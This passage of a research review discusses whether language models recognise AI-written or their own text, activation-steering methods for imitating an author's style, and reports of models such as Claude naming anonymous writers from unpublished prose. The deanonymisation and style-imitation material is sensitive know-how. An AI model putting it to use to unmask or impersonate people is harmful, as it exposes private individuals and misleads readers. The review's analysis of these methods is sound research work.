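| Formality stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels made the model very good at judging news and fairly good at judging textbook summaries, even though the AI texts in both collections came from models that had written none of the training articles. The same training made it worse than chance on the chat messages.

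Laubrock then checked whether the trained model was applying clues from news to the chat messages. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news gave each message a score. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the trained model's answers, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. Word counts from the same news articles had a correlation of 0.32 with the trained model's answers, and added almost nothing once the probe's scores were taken into account. This is good evidence that the training taught the model to use information it already represented, even where that information was misleading.

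It doesn't explain the original drop of 0.34. Training on the ordinary conversations alone left the answers close to the base model's, whereas the developers' fine-tuning had lowered them on the newspaper segments and summaries. The developers used about 940,000 conversations and updated all of the model's weights, while Laubrock trained only a small set of added weights.

### Can a model recognise its own text?

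A model that can tell its own text from human writing may only be recognising AI text in general. Evidence that it recognises its own text has to come from comparisons with text by other models.

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that the post-trained model could recognise its own text in several tasks, while the base model did poorly. Controlling for text length removed most of the post-trained model's success at telling its own text from other models'. They also extracted a direction from the residual stream. Adding it made the model claim to have written a text, and subtracting it made the model deny this, whoever the real author was. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cognitive Surgery* that controlling the claim in this way does not make it more accurate. The direction may therefore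 represent the claim "I wrote this" more than the evidence for it.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) reported much stronger results in *LLM Self-Recognition*, where they also developed a way to plant a detectable signature in a model's text. They asked four small models to summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences. For each model, they averaged the activations over a summary's tokens and trained a linear classifier to tell the model's summaries from the BBC's. They compared the classifier with perplexity, which they expected to be lower for a model's own summaries.

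When the models also saw the article, the classifier and perplexity both reached AUCs of at least 0.97. Without the article, the classifier still scored between 0.986 and nearly 1, but perplexity was close to chance for the three Llama models (0.47 to 0.52) and well below chance for Ministral 3 8B (0.32). Perplexity probably failed because a news summary is hard to predict largely due to its names and events, which are the same whoever wrote it. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral may have found the BBC summaries more predictable because it had seen some of them in training.

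The classifier's results are impressive for such short texts, but they don't show self-recognition in the stricter sense. All the texts by other authors came from the BBC, so the classifier could have learned any difference between the BBC's house style and a chatbot's. Comparing the classifier with a word-count baseline, which did so well on Laubrock's textbook summaries, would show how much the activations add. A better test would keep the articles and replace the BBC's summaries with summaries by another model.

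Zhou and colleagues compared three 8-billion-parameter models by showing them one text at a time and asking whether they had written it. The models answered correctly less than half the time on average, even though their final-layer activations differed depending on the text's source. Zhou and colleagues call this difference "implicit territorial awareness" and tried to make it explicit.

Their method starts with texts whose source is known. For each class, the model's own texts and the others, they find the main axes along which the last token's activations lie. For a new text with activations $h$, they calculate how much of $h$ lies along each set of axes $V$:

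$$E=\lVert V^\top h\rVert$$

The method picks the class with the larger $E$, then edits the activations so that the model gives the matching answer. The table shows the accuracy for Qwen3 8B.

| Qwen's texts mixed with texts by | Qwen's own answers | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 46% | 99.5% |
| ChatGPT | 33% | 94% |
| A DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B | 47% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 66% |

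The improvement comes from the classifier, which determines the answer before the model gives it. A classifier based on word counts could steer the answer in the same way, so the improvement is not evidence that the model has become self-aware. The figures are more useful as a measure of how much easier it is to separate AI text from human text than to separate one small model's text from another's.

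Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor original answers to information lost when the model turns its final activations into word probabilities. This seems unlikely, because the vocabulary has far more entries than the activations have numbers, so the full list of probabilities should preserve nearly everything. The answer uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A simpler explanation, which fits Laubrock's training study, is that the model never learned to connect the relevant information to those two words.

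### Length and layout in computer code

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested self-recognition with short Python programs. Code suits the question because a program's style can change while its function stays the same. They first showed GPT-5 and four other commercial models one solution to a programming problem at a time and asked whether the model had written it. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on its own solutions and its accuracy on others', was between 49% and 58%. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because two thirds of the solutions came from other models, so always answering "no" would score 67%.

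The models then chose their own solution from a pair. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. GPT-5, which writes long, well-documented code, was right 82% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, but always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions were shorter, was right only about 30% of the time.

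Most of the models seem to have followed a rule like choosing the longer and better-documented solution as their own. This works for models that write that way but fails for the others, which is another way for a judgment to fall below chance.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the comments and type labels, renamed the variables and standardised the layout. The programs still passed the same tests, but ten of twelve repeated results fell to chance. The other two followed a remaining difference in length. A trained classifier could still separate most of the pairs, so the code contained further evidence that the models did not use. The order of items in a prompt can also inflate scores. An early version listed the solutions and their authors' names in the same order, and most models scored between 86% and 99% just by following it.

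### Frontier models can recognise AI text and name the lab

These mostly negative results seem hard to reconcile with those of Desai and colleagues, who found in November 2026 that the strongest models can detect AI text as well as specialised detectors. They gave models 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, one at a time, and asked separately who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised the prose as AI-written in 97% of the fully AI-written documents, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents, while Pangram flagged none.

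The hardest cases were texts in which an AI had rewritten or polished a person's work. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised AI prose in 81% of these, though some edits changed only about 2% of the words. Memorised datasets are unlikely to explain the overall result, because the frontier models agreed with Pangram 93% to 98% of the time on 1,000 news articles published after all the models had come out.

Desai and colleagues also asked five models which lab's AI had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. The table shows how often each model was right.

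| Model asked | Lab, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Lab, for texts from the other eight labs | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three best models almost always recognised text from the three largest labs. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", so some of their correct answers may reflect how often they gave those answers. Naming the exact model was much harder. Fable 5.2 named the correct model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same lab.

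In their explanations, the models cited fairly ordinary habits. They associated Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, GPT with hedged claims and no comma before the last item in a list, and Gemini with clichés and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. Repeating the test with standardised punctuation would show how much the models rely on punctuation.

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. This fits reports that the developers of Kimi and GLM trained models on Claude's output, which would pass on some of Claude's style. Recognising a lab's style therefore doesn't establish which lab's model produced the text.

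### Why the findings differ

Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words, while Laubrock's chat messages had 25. EditLens, a detector trained on English text, performed very differently across the kinds of German text Laubrock tested. Its AUC was 0.99 for the textbook summaries, 0.73 for the newspaper segments and 0.57 for the chat messages. German itself was therefore not an obstacle, at least for that detector. The chat messages were also unusually difficult because Laubrock had the AI models imitate individual students and then revise their messages in response to the students' criticism.

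Three models took part in both studies, which helps to separate the effect of the texts from the effect of the model and rules out model generation as the reason for the gap in their results. In Desai and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 correctly judged who wrote the prose for 81% to 85% of an 860-document sample, where always answering "AI" would have scored 68%. In a pilot by Laubrock, none of them identified more than 16% of the AI chat messages as AI, even though GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had written those messages.

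However, the pilot makes the larger models look worse than they were. Laubrock also asked for confidence ratings, which gave Opus 4.6 an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 across five versions of the prompt. It usually rated the AI messages as more likely to be AI, but not by enough to change its answer. GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model in the pilot, had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, so it usually rated the AI messages as less likely to be AI.

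Small models did badly on the textbook summaries even though the clues were plentiful, so the models' age and size probably matter more here than the difficulty of the texts. On the same 860 documents, accuracy at telling whether the prose was human or AI rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Fable 5.2, averaged across the four combinations of human and AI prose and ideas. Recent models have also had more AI text to learn from. By one estimate, AI text made up 31% of the text on good-quality web pages from August 2026.

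The prompts differed too. Laubrock read off the probability of a one-word answer, so the models had no chance to reason. Desai and colleagues asked for a list of observations with quotations, then for reasoning and a verdict. Asking for explanations raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by more than 10 points when it had to recognise a person's ideas in AI prose. Nobody has varied length, language, prompt and model separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. A good start would be to test a current frontier model on short German messages with both prompts, but Laubrock's collections are confidential, so other researchers would need to gather new ones.

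### Self-knowledge or ordinary regularities?

We would expect almost all of these results if models detect ordinary regularities in text. Word counts do as well as Laubrock's probes, length predicts which model claims a program as its own, and an attentive reader could notice the habits that identify a lab.

These regularities are real, but many are specific to one genre or model version, which is why accuracy falls when the texts change. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to identify which of five model families wrote a text of 90 to 220 words. It trains a separate version of one language model for each family and picks the family whose version predicts the text best. Accuracy was 99.7% on familiar kinds of text from familiar models, 84% on text from newer models in the same families, and 74% when the kind of text changed as well.

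A model does have one clue more specific to itself, which is how likely it would have been to write the text. Ardoin and colleagues' perplexity scores measured this directly, but they worked only when the model also saw the article. Somebody who shows a model an anonymous text usually doesn't have the prompt behind it, so this clue would be of little help. Ko and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing predictions for the same text from several versions of a model, which cancels out much of the effect of how difficult the subject matter is.

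If a model truly recognises its own text, it should identify that text more accurately than equally capable models do. A fair test would need to match passages for length and topic and correct for models that tend to name themselves as the author. The results on naming labs give little sign of such an advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 98% of the time across the three largest labs, so it must have recognised text by OpenAI's and Google's models nearly as reliably as text by Anthropic's, including text by two models released after it.

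## Steering a model toward one author's style

Researchers can also change what a model writes by changing its activations during generation. A steering vector is a direction they add to the activations, and a style vector is a steering vector meant to make the output resemble a particular person's writing. Making a style vector requires samples of that person's work but no further training of the model.

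Style vectors improve imitation, usually by a modest amount. The experiments don't support treating that improvement as evidence of where the model represents an author's style.

### Building the vector

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues published an early version in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (2024). As Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) describe it in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, the method takes a model's average activations for texts in the target style and subtracts its average for texts in other styles, at each layer $\ell$:

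$$s_\ell=\bar h_\ell(\text{target style})-\bar h_\ell(\text{other styles})$$

If the two sets of texts are also about different subjects, the vector will contain topic as well as style.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same pairs as for their probes: a user's own text $y_i$ and an AI text $\hat y_i$ written for the same input $x_i$. They ran the model they wanted to steer on the input followed by each text, and subtracted the last token's activations:

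$$d_i=h_\ell(x_i,y_i)-h_\ell(x_i,\hat y_i)$$

They then tried three ways of turning a user's $n$ differences into one vector, in a method they call StyleVector:

- Mean difference: $s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i$
- Logistic regression: $s=w/\lVert w\rVert$, where $w$ holds the weights of a probe trained to separate the user's texts from the model's
- Principal component: the $s$ of length 1 that makes $\sum_i (d_i\cdot s)^2$ as large as possible

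The principal component has no built-in sign, because squaring gives $s$ and $-s$ the same total. A researcher has to choose the one that points towards the user, for example by checking it against the mean difference. The second and third formulas always give a vector of length 1, while a mean difference can have any length, so the same strength setting can change the model's activations by very different amounts.

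All three improved the output, and the mean difference did so well that Zhang and colleagues made it their default. To steer the model, they add the vector at one layer, for every token $t$ that the model generates:

$$h'_{\ell,t}=h_{\ell,t}+\alpha s$$

### Choosing the layer and the strength

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. For each task, Zhang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the layer by trying different values on validation texts. Steering worked best from about layer 15 of 32 onwards. A negative $\alpha$ pushed the output away from the user's style and gave lower scores than no steering. A large positive $\alpha$ disrupted the text.

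The right steering strength depends on the text. Tran and colleagues measured this by having a model rewrite one Reddit user's comment in the style of another user. The style score in the table is the cosine similarity between the rewrite and samples of the target author's writing, using the style embedding from Wegmann and colleagues. The meaning score is the similarity between the rewrite and the original comment, using an embedding of meaning.

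| Strength α | Style | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.196 | 0.807 |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
| 0.7 | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.296 |
| Chosen for each text | 0.480 | 0.694 |

Past 0.5, a stronger push made both scores worse. For the last row, Tran and colleagues searched for a separate strength for each text. The search starts from a value that worked on earlier texts and raises it in steps of 0.05 until the output breaks down, or lowers it until the output recovers. Output counts as broken if it repeats itself or reaches the length limit without finishing. Among the strengths that remain, the search maximises

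$$J(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha\,|y_\alpha|}{1+P(\alpha)}$$

Here $|y_\alpha|$ is the length of the output, and $P$ is a penalty that grows as the steered model's next-token probabilities move away from the unsteered model's or collapse onto a few tokens. The formula doesn't measure style or meaning. The search finds roughly the strongest steering that each text can tolerate, and it favours longer outputs, so anyone who uses it should check output length.

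### What StyleVector gained

Zhang and colleagues tested StyleVector on six tasks, such as writing a headline, a product review or a Reddit post for a particular user. They scored the output with ROUGE-L and METEOR, which measure how much of its wording matches what the user wrote. Averaged over the tasks and both measures, StyleVector beat the unsteered model by about 8%. The gain in ROUGE-L ranged from 0.2% for paper abstracts to 25.8% for paper titles. StyleVector also scored higher on ROUGE-L in every task than either fine-tuning the model for each user or adding the user's past texts to the prompt. It needs 0.01 MB of storage per user, compared with 17 MB for fine-tuning.

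A small demonstration suggests that the vector carries specific habits of wording and punctuation. One user's past headlines often contained a colon and the words "tips" and "for", and the steered headline had all three. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT rewrite the past headlines to end with exclamation marks and then rebuilt the vector, the new headline also ended with one. When they removed the colons instead, the steered headline no longer had a colon.

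As with the probes, each pair contrasts a human text with an AI text, so some of the 8% gain could come from making the output more like human writing in general. Steering the model with another user's vector would show how much. If that vector helped nearly as much as the user's own, little of the gain would be due to individual style.

### SteerX: not every word reflects the user

StyleVector uses everything in a user's past texts, including stock phrases that anyone might write. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, tried to keep only the tokens that depend on who is writing. They scored each token by how much more probable it becomes when a language model has also seen the user's other texts:

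$$\Delta_t=\ln p(\text{token}\mid\text{other texts by the user})-\ln p(\text{token}\mid\text{no other texts})$$

SteerX keeps the tokens that score above a threshold, and a language model turns them into a short description of the user's style. The style vector is then a weighted average of two differences, one between the user's text and a neutral text, and one between the description and the neutral text.

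The score is a log likelihood ratio, much like those Mosteller and Wallace used, but it does not separate style from topic. In the Federalist example, knowing that the writer is Hamilton raises the expected rate of "upon" from 1.6 to 3 per 1,000 words. The word's score is ln(3/1.6), or about 0.63, just below the 0.7 threshold that Zhao and colleagues used for Reddit posts. The name of a film that the user keeps writing about would easily exceed that threshold. Zhao and colleagues also used only the two past texts most similar to the current request, which makes shared topic words even more likely.

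The description causes another problem, because a description of a terse writer may not be terse itself. For Reddit posts, the description had 90% of the weight.

Zhao and colleagues also applied SteerX to context steering, which compares the model's next-token scores with and without the user's past texts in the prompt and amplifies the difference. Context steering doesn't edit the activations. The table gives METEOR scores for 100 users.

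| Model and task | Style vector | With SteerX | Context steering | With SteerX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reviews | 0.2099 | 0.2140 | 0.2168 | 0.2238 |
| Qwen3 8B, Reddit posts | 0.1896 | 0.1940 | 0.2086 | 0.2089 |
| Qwen3 14B, reviews | 0.2199 | 0.2191 | 0.2184 | 0.2243 |
| Qwen3 14B, Reddit posts | 0.2148 | 0.2154 | 0.2237 | 0.2329 |

SteerX raised the style vector's score in three of the four tests, but by at most 0.0044. With 100 users, a difference that small could easily be noise. SteerX helped context steering somewhat more.

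### GLASS: removing leftover topic

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* that style vectors still contain a lot of information about topic, and that one vector can't cover all the situations in which a person writes. Their method, GLASS, uses a global vector for the user and a local vector for each kind of request.

The global vector comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into features $f$, and a decoder turns the features back into approximate activations $\hat h$:

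$$f=\max(0,\,W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

GLASS averages the sparse autoencoder features over every token the user has written and decodes the average. Chen and colleagues expect these features to separate style from topic, but GLASS keeps all of them. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the average gives the same result as averaging the decoded activations. If the autoencoder is accurate, that result is close to the plain average of the user's activations, which includes their topics and whatever is common to all text. Any filtering has to come from the autoencoder's errors. Replacing the decoded average with the plain one lowered ROUGE-L on titles of papers from 0.406 to 0.383, so the errors may remove something unhelpful, but nobody has shown that it is topic. Selecting the features that respond to style and dropping the rest would test the idea more directly.

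To compute the local vectors, GLASS groups the user's past requests by vocabulary. Within each group, it takes the activations for the user's real texts, read after examples by the same user, and subtracts the activations for the model's own answers, written after examples by other users. This again compares human text with AI text.

With Llama 3 8B and 200 users, GLASS had a higher ROUGE-L than StyleVector on all four tasks. GPT-5 rated the output on five measures of personalisation and also scored GLASS highest on all four tasks. The average ratings were between 1.99 and 2.16 on a scale where 1 means generic or unrelated and 5 means a strong match, so even the best imitations were not close to the users' writing. GPT-5 was given the text that the user had written for each request, so it could have rewarded matching content as well as style.

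### FleetPilot: comparing users with other users

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, changed the comparison itself. Their method, FleetPilot, gives the model the same request $X_i$ and the same response $Y_i$ twice. Before one copy it places some of the user's own past texts, $C_i^+$, and before the other it places texts by other users, $C_i^-$. The vector is the difference in the average activations over the response:

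$$\Delta_i=\bar h(Y_i\mid C_i^+,X_i)-\bar h(Y_i\mid C_i^-,X_i)$$

Since the response is identical in both contexts, the vector can't simply contrast human with AI writing, which is a real improvement over StyleVector. But FleetPilot picks the user's texts for their similarity to the request and samples other users' texts without regard to similarity, so the two contexts also differ in relevance. Du and colleagues acknowledge that topic, length and factual content may affect the vector. Choosing the other users' texts that are most similar to the request would make the comparison fairer.

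FleetPilot also builds a new vector for each request by averaging the vectors from the user's most similar past requests. Within a layer, it keeps separate vectors for the residual stream after attention and the output of the feed-forward part, and adds each vector back where it came from.

On headlines, the model's ROUGE-L was 0.130 with no information about the user and 0.151 with three or five of the user's past examples in the prompt. StyleVector raised the 0.151 to 0.154, and FleetPilot raised it to 0.167. The examples therefore raised the score more than either vector did.

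The table compares the three methods with StyleVector, using each paper's own tests.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Task and measure | StyleVector | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerX | Parts of a text say little about the user | Reviews, METEOR | 0.210 | 0.214 |
| GLASS | Leftover topic, one vector for every situation | Headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.152 | 0.164 |
| FleetPilot | Different texts in each pair, one vector for every request | Headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.154 | 0.167 |

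These gains may depend on who ran the test. When Chen and colleagues tested Fints, an earlier method by Du and colleagues that also tailors its vectors to each request, it did worse than StyleVector on headlines (0.144 against 0.152). An independent comparison of all these methods on the same users would be more convincing than the papers' own results.

### Separate vectors for different aspects of style

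Tran and colleagues questioned whether a single contrast can capture an author's style. A writer might be distinctive for blunt sentences, heavy use of "you" and a sarcastic tone, and one vector could blur these traits together or cancel them out. Their method, A3S, makes a separate vector for each of seven aspects taken from textbooks on rhetoric and composition: tone, diction, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface form (such as capitals and emojis).

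A3S starts from a sample of the author's writing, $t$. For each aspect $d$, it asks the model to rewrite the sample with the opposite quality and the same meaning. It might turn a funny text serious, or change "I" to "she". It then subtracts the average activations for four such rewrites, $t_{d,1}$ to $t_{d,4}$, from those for the sample:

$$s_d=h(t)-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}h(t_{d,k})$$

According to the paper, the model always chose the most probable token, which would make four rewrites from one prompt identical. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore check how the rewrites vary.

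The rewrites often changed more than they were supposed to. For each aspect, GPT-4.1 rated how much 200 rewrites had changed in six respects. The table shows how often the intended aspect changed most, along with two results explained below.

| Aspect | Intended aspect changed most | Share of vector length outside the common direction | Style score when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (diction) | 98.5% | 0.37 | 0.310 |
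| Tone | 93.5% | 0.36 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 87.0% | 0.55 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 63.5% | 0.82 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 50.5% | 0.83 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 25.5% | 0.83 | 0.399 |

Replacing one word with another leaves the rest of a text unchanged, but reorganising an argument also changes its sentences and vocabulary, so the vectors' names are only rough labels. For example, the best single vector came from rewrites meant to change figurative language, but half of those rewrites changed something else more than they changed figurative language.

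### A shared component and conflicting residuals

For 15 authors, Tran and colleagues compared the aspect vectors with one another and found that all of them pointed in broadly similar directions. They called the first principal component, the direction that best accounts for all of an author's aspect vectors, the shared authorship backbone. They then subtracted each vector's part along that direction. On average, the remaining vector, or residual, was 63% as long as the original, and 60% of the pairs of residuals pointed in partly opposite directions.

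The 63% is a ratio of lengths. The residual and the shared part are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem, a vector whose residual has 0.63 of its length has a shared part with $\sqrt{1-0.63^2}$, or about 0.78, of its length, rather than 0.37. On average, the shared part is still the larger one.

Averaging vectors can cancel their conflicting residuals. For example, if the vector for tone is (3, 1) and the vector for structure is (3, −1), their average is (3, 0). The average keeps the 3 they share but loses the 1 and −1, which are all that distinguish them.

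To lose less, A3S combines the vectors with a method called PCB-Merging, which other researchers designed for merging the weights of several models. In its basic form, the method multiplies each vector by a weight, number by number, and adds up the results:

$$s=\sum_d (R_d+A_d)\odot s_d$$

$R_d$ is each number in the vector's share of the total size of all the aspects' numbers in that position. $A_d$ is the cosine similarity between the vector and the other vectors. The weighting can't preserve conflicting numbers of the same size, so (3, 1) and (3, −1) give (7.8, 0). With (3, 2) and (3, −1), averaging gives (3, 0.5) and the weighting gives about (6.7, 1.6), which raises the second number from 17% of the first to 24%. The method therefore favours the aspect with the larger number where two aspects conflict.

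The 60% figure is not good evidence that the aspects really conflict. Removing the direction that best fits a set of vectors forces the residuals to balance around it, as 1 and −1 do in the example. If six vectors shared one component and were otherwise random noise, almost every pair of residuals would have a negative cosine, around −0.2.

The better evidence comes from steering with the residuals. Tran and colleagues held the shared component fixed and added the combined residual $r$ in different amounts:

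$$v(\lambda)=u_{\text{shared}}+\lambda r$$

A negative $\lambda$ reverses the residual, and a value above 1 amplifies it.

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style score | 0.153 | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.310 | 0.339 | 0.359 |

Reversing the residual made the imitation worse and amplifying it made it better, so the residual must contain something about the target's style. The comparison between −1 and 1 is the most useful, because the two vectors have about the same length and differ mainly in the direction of the residual. The rise from 0 to 1.5 is harder to interpret, because adding the residual also lengthens the vector, which strengthens the steering. Strength has a large effect even with the shared component alone, where raising $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.5 lifted the score from 0.088 to 0.267.

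The residual did not work by itself, scoring −0.166 at the same strength. Combining many aspects also added little. Figurative language alone scored 0.463, adding tone raised this to 0.483, and the final four aspects (figurative language, tone, perspective and structure) scored 0.485. Using all the aspects lowered the score to 0.388. A single contrast between the sample and a neutral rewrite scored only 0.055, so most of the improvement seems to come from asking for an opposite rewrite instead of a neutral one.

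### How people judged the imitations

Tran and colleagues compared A3S with TinyStyler (Horvitz and colleagues, 2024), a small language model trained to rewrite text to match an authorship embedding. TinyStyler's training data came from the same Reddit collection as the test data, which should have given it an advantage.

People made 210 judgments of 70 pairs of rewrites without knowing which system produced each rewrite. They preferred A3S 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred A3S 61.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.3% to 69.7%). This is good evidence of a moderate advantage on short texts. The researchers chose the items with the shortest texts to reduce the reading, so the result might be different for longer ones.

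A method can win the comparison and still produce unconvincing imitations. One target author sometimes wrote in capitals, and A3S rewrote "Verratti is practically untouchable" as "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!" The output exaggerates the author's habit and adds errors that were not in the sample.

### How automatic scores mislead

The table gives results for the Reddit task. Every steering method and the direct prompt used Qwen3 4B. Each of the three style scores measures the output's similarity to the target author's sample in a different embedding, on a scale where 0.5 means a cosine of zero. Overlap is the ROUGE-L between the output and that sample, so lower is better. Length is the output's length divided by the original comment's.

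| Method | LUAR | Wegmann and colleagues' embedding | StyleDistance | Meaning | Overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.894 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.26 |
| Konen and colleagues | 0.651 | 0.512 | 0.846 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 2.24 |
| StyleVector | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.862 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.58 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.40 |
| A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.873 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.26 |

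Simply asking the model to imitate the sample gave the best scores on two of the three embeddings and the second best on the other. But the outputs were 14 times as long as the original comments and shared much of their wording with the sample, so the model was largely copying. Copied sentences score high because they are in the author's style, so a study that reported only style scores would have ranked this method first.

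Length can also skew evaluations, though less obviously. TinyStyler's rewrites were on average 4.4 times as long as the originals, and a longer text gives an embedding more to match. On long-form writing, TinyStyler instead cut texts to about a third of their length. GPT-4.1 preferred A3S in 93.9% of its decisions on those texts, probably in part because TinyStyler's versions were missing text.

The choice of embedding can also change the ranking. TinyStyler scored highest of all on the embedding from Wegmann and colleagues and lowest on LUAR. Tran and colleagues point out that TinyStyler used the Wegmann embedding both to represent the target style and to select training examples, so it was in effect trained for that test. A3S also benefited somewhat, because that embedding was one of the main scores in the tests that guided the choice of aspects. LUAR wasn't used in TinyStyler's training,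 so it is a fairer test. On LUAR, A3S led StyleVector by only 0.005.

The main measure for StyleVector, GLASS and FleetPilot is overlap with the user's real text. A model scores higher on this measure if it guesses what the user said, so a headline could fit the user's style perfectly and still score poorly because it shares no words with the real one.

None of these scores measures whether the imitation resembles one person more than other people with similar habits. Making any comment more casual, for example, would bring it closer to the writing of most Reddit users. The Reddit test has 15 target authors, so a researcher could compare each rewrite with writing by all 15 that wasn't used to build the vectors, and check whether the intended author is the closest match more often than the one time in 15 expected by chance.

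### What a working vector says about location

Steering often works best in the middle or later layers, but the location is not very specific. Tran and colleagues steered layers 8 to 18 of one model and 11 to 31 of another. Chen and colleagues recommend placing the global vector at a higher layer than the local one, but for all four tasks they list the global vector at layer 19 and the local one at layer 23. When Du and colleagues steered at one place within a layer at a time, ROUGE-L on headlines was 0.159 after attention, 0.154 at the feed-forward output and 0.158 at the end of the layer.

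Steering can succeed at a layer where the model doesn't normally handle style, because later layers can read whatever a researcher adds to the residual stream. For example, a vector added at layer 15 can work even if the model normally handles style at layer 20. Steering might also fail at an early layer that does represent style, because later layers overwrite the addition.

A vector can steer a model toward an author's style whether or not the model uses that direction when it recognises or continues the author's writing. For example, adding any vector that makes colons and exclamation marks more likely will help the model imitate someone who uses them a lot. Steering can also work without a vector inside the network. Context steering adjusts only the final next-token scores, and it still beat the style vector in three of the four comparisons by Zhao and colleagues.

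To test whether a model uses an author's style vector, a researcher could show it several of the author's texts and remove the activations' component along the vector while the model writes a continuation. If the author's style fades more than it does when the researcher removes another author's vector of the same length, the model probably depends on the first vector's direction.

The shared component in A3S needs particular caution because it accounts for most of the effect. On the Reddit development texts, the style score was about −0.20 without steering, 0.27 with the shared component alone and 0.34 with the residual added. Tran and colleagues interpret this component as authorship, but every aspect vector is the same human text minus a rewrite by the same model. Even if the rewrites' vectors were unrelated to each other and to the human text's vector, and all had the same length, the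 differences would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The rewrites probably also share habits, such as correct spelling and complete sentences, in which case the shared component would partly represent how the author differs from the model that wrote them.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest repeating the analysis with rewrites by other models. Comparing the 15 authors' shared components would be even easier. If the components all point in nearly the same direction, that direction can't distinguish one author from another.

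## Naming the writer of a single text

A model that recognises a lab's style only has to choose among a few dozen AI models, whereas a human text could be by almost anyone. The strongest models can still often name the writer from the text alone if the writer has published a lot online, but they rarely can if the writer has published little.

### Kelsey Piper's test and the attempts to repeat it

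In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could name her as the writer of texts she had never published. Given her comments on a pupil's schoolwork, Claude named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Claude and ChatGPT both identified her from a film review, though she had never published one. The previous Claude model had answered wrongly a week earlier.

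The amount of text Claude needed to identify a writer varied. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports the shortest sample. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes Piper as saying that Claude needed about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel. Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle repeated the test with a chapter of her unpublished science fiction, and Claude needed 1,132 words, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026).

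Piper and McArdle are both well known, but *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reports the same result for Stevens, who describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet. Claude denied knowing who he was but reliably named him from his writing. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists several more successes.

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills tested AI on passages by friends who publish little under their real names, and it could not identify them. Claude also failed to identify a friend of Piper's who had little writing online. Mills argues that Piper is an easy case because she is famous in a niche whose style she typifies, so a model that recognises only the niche might still guess her name.

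These reports show that the ability exists, but not how common it is. Most of the people who tried it write a lot in public, and successes are more likely to be reported than failures. Anyone who tests their own writing while logged in also risks revealing their identity to the model. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, the coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when asked who had written one of that person's texts. Piper checked her result through the API, which carried no such information, and got the same answer each time.

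### 18,677 texts, and no list of candidates

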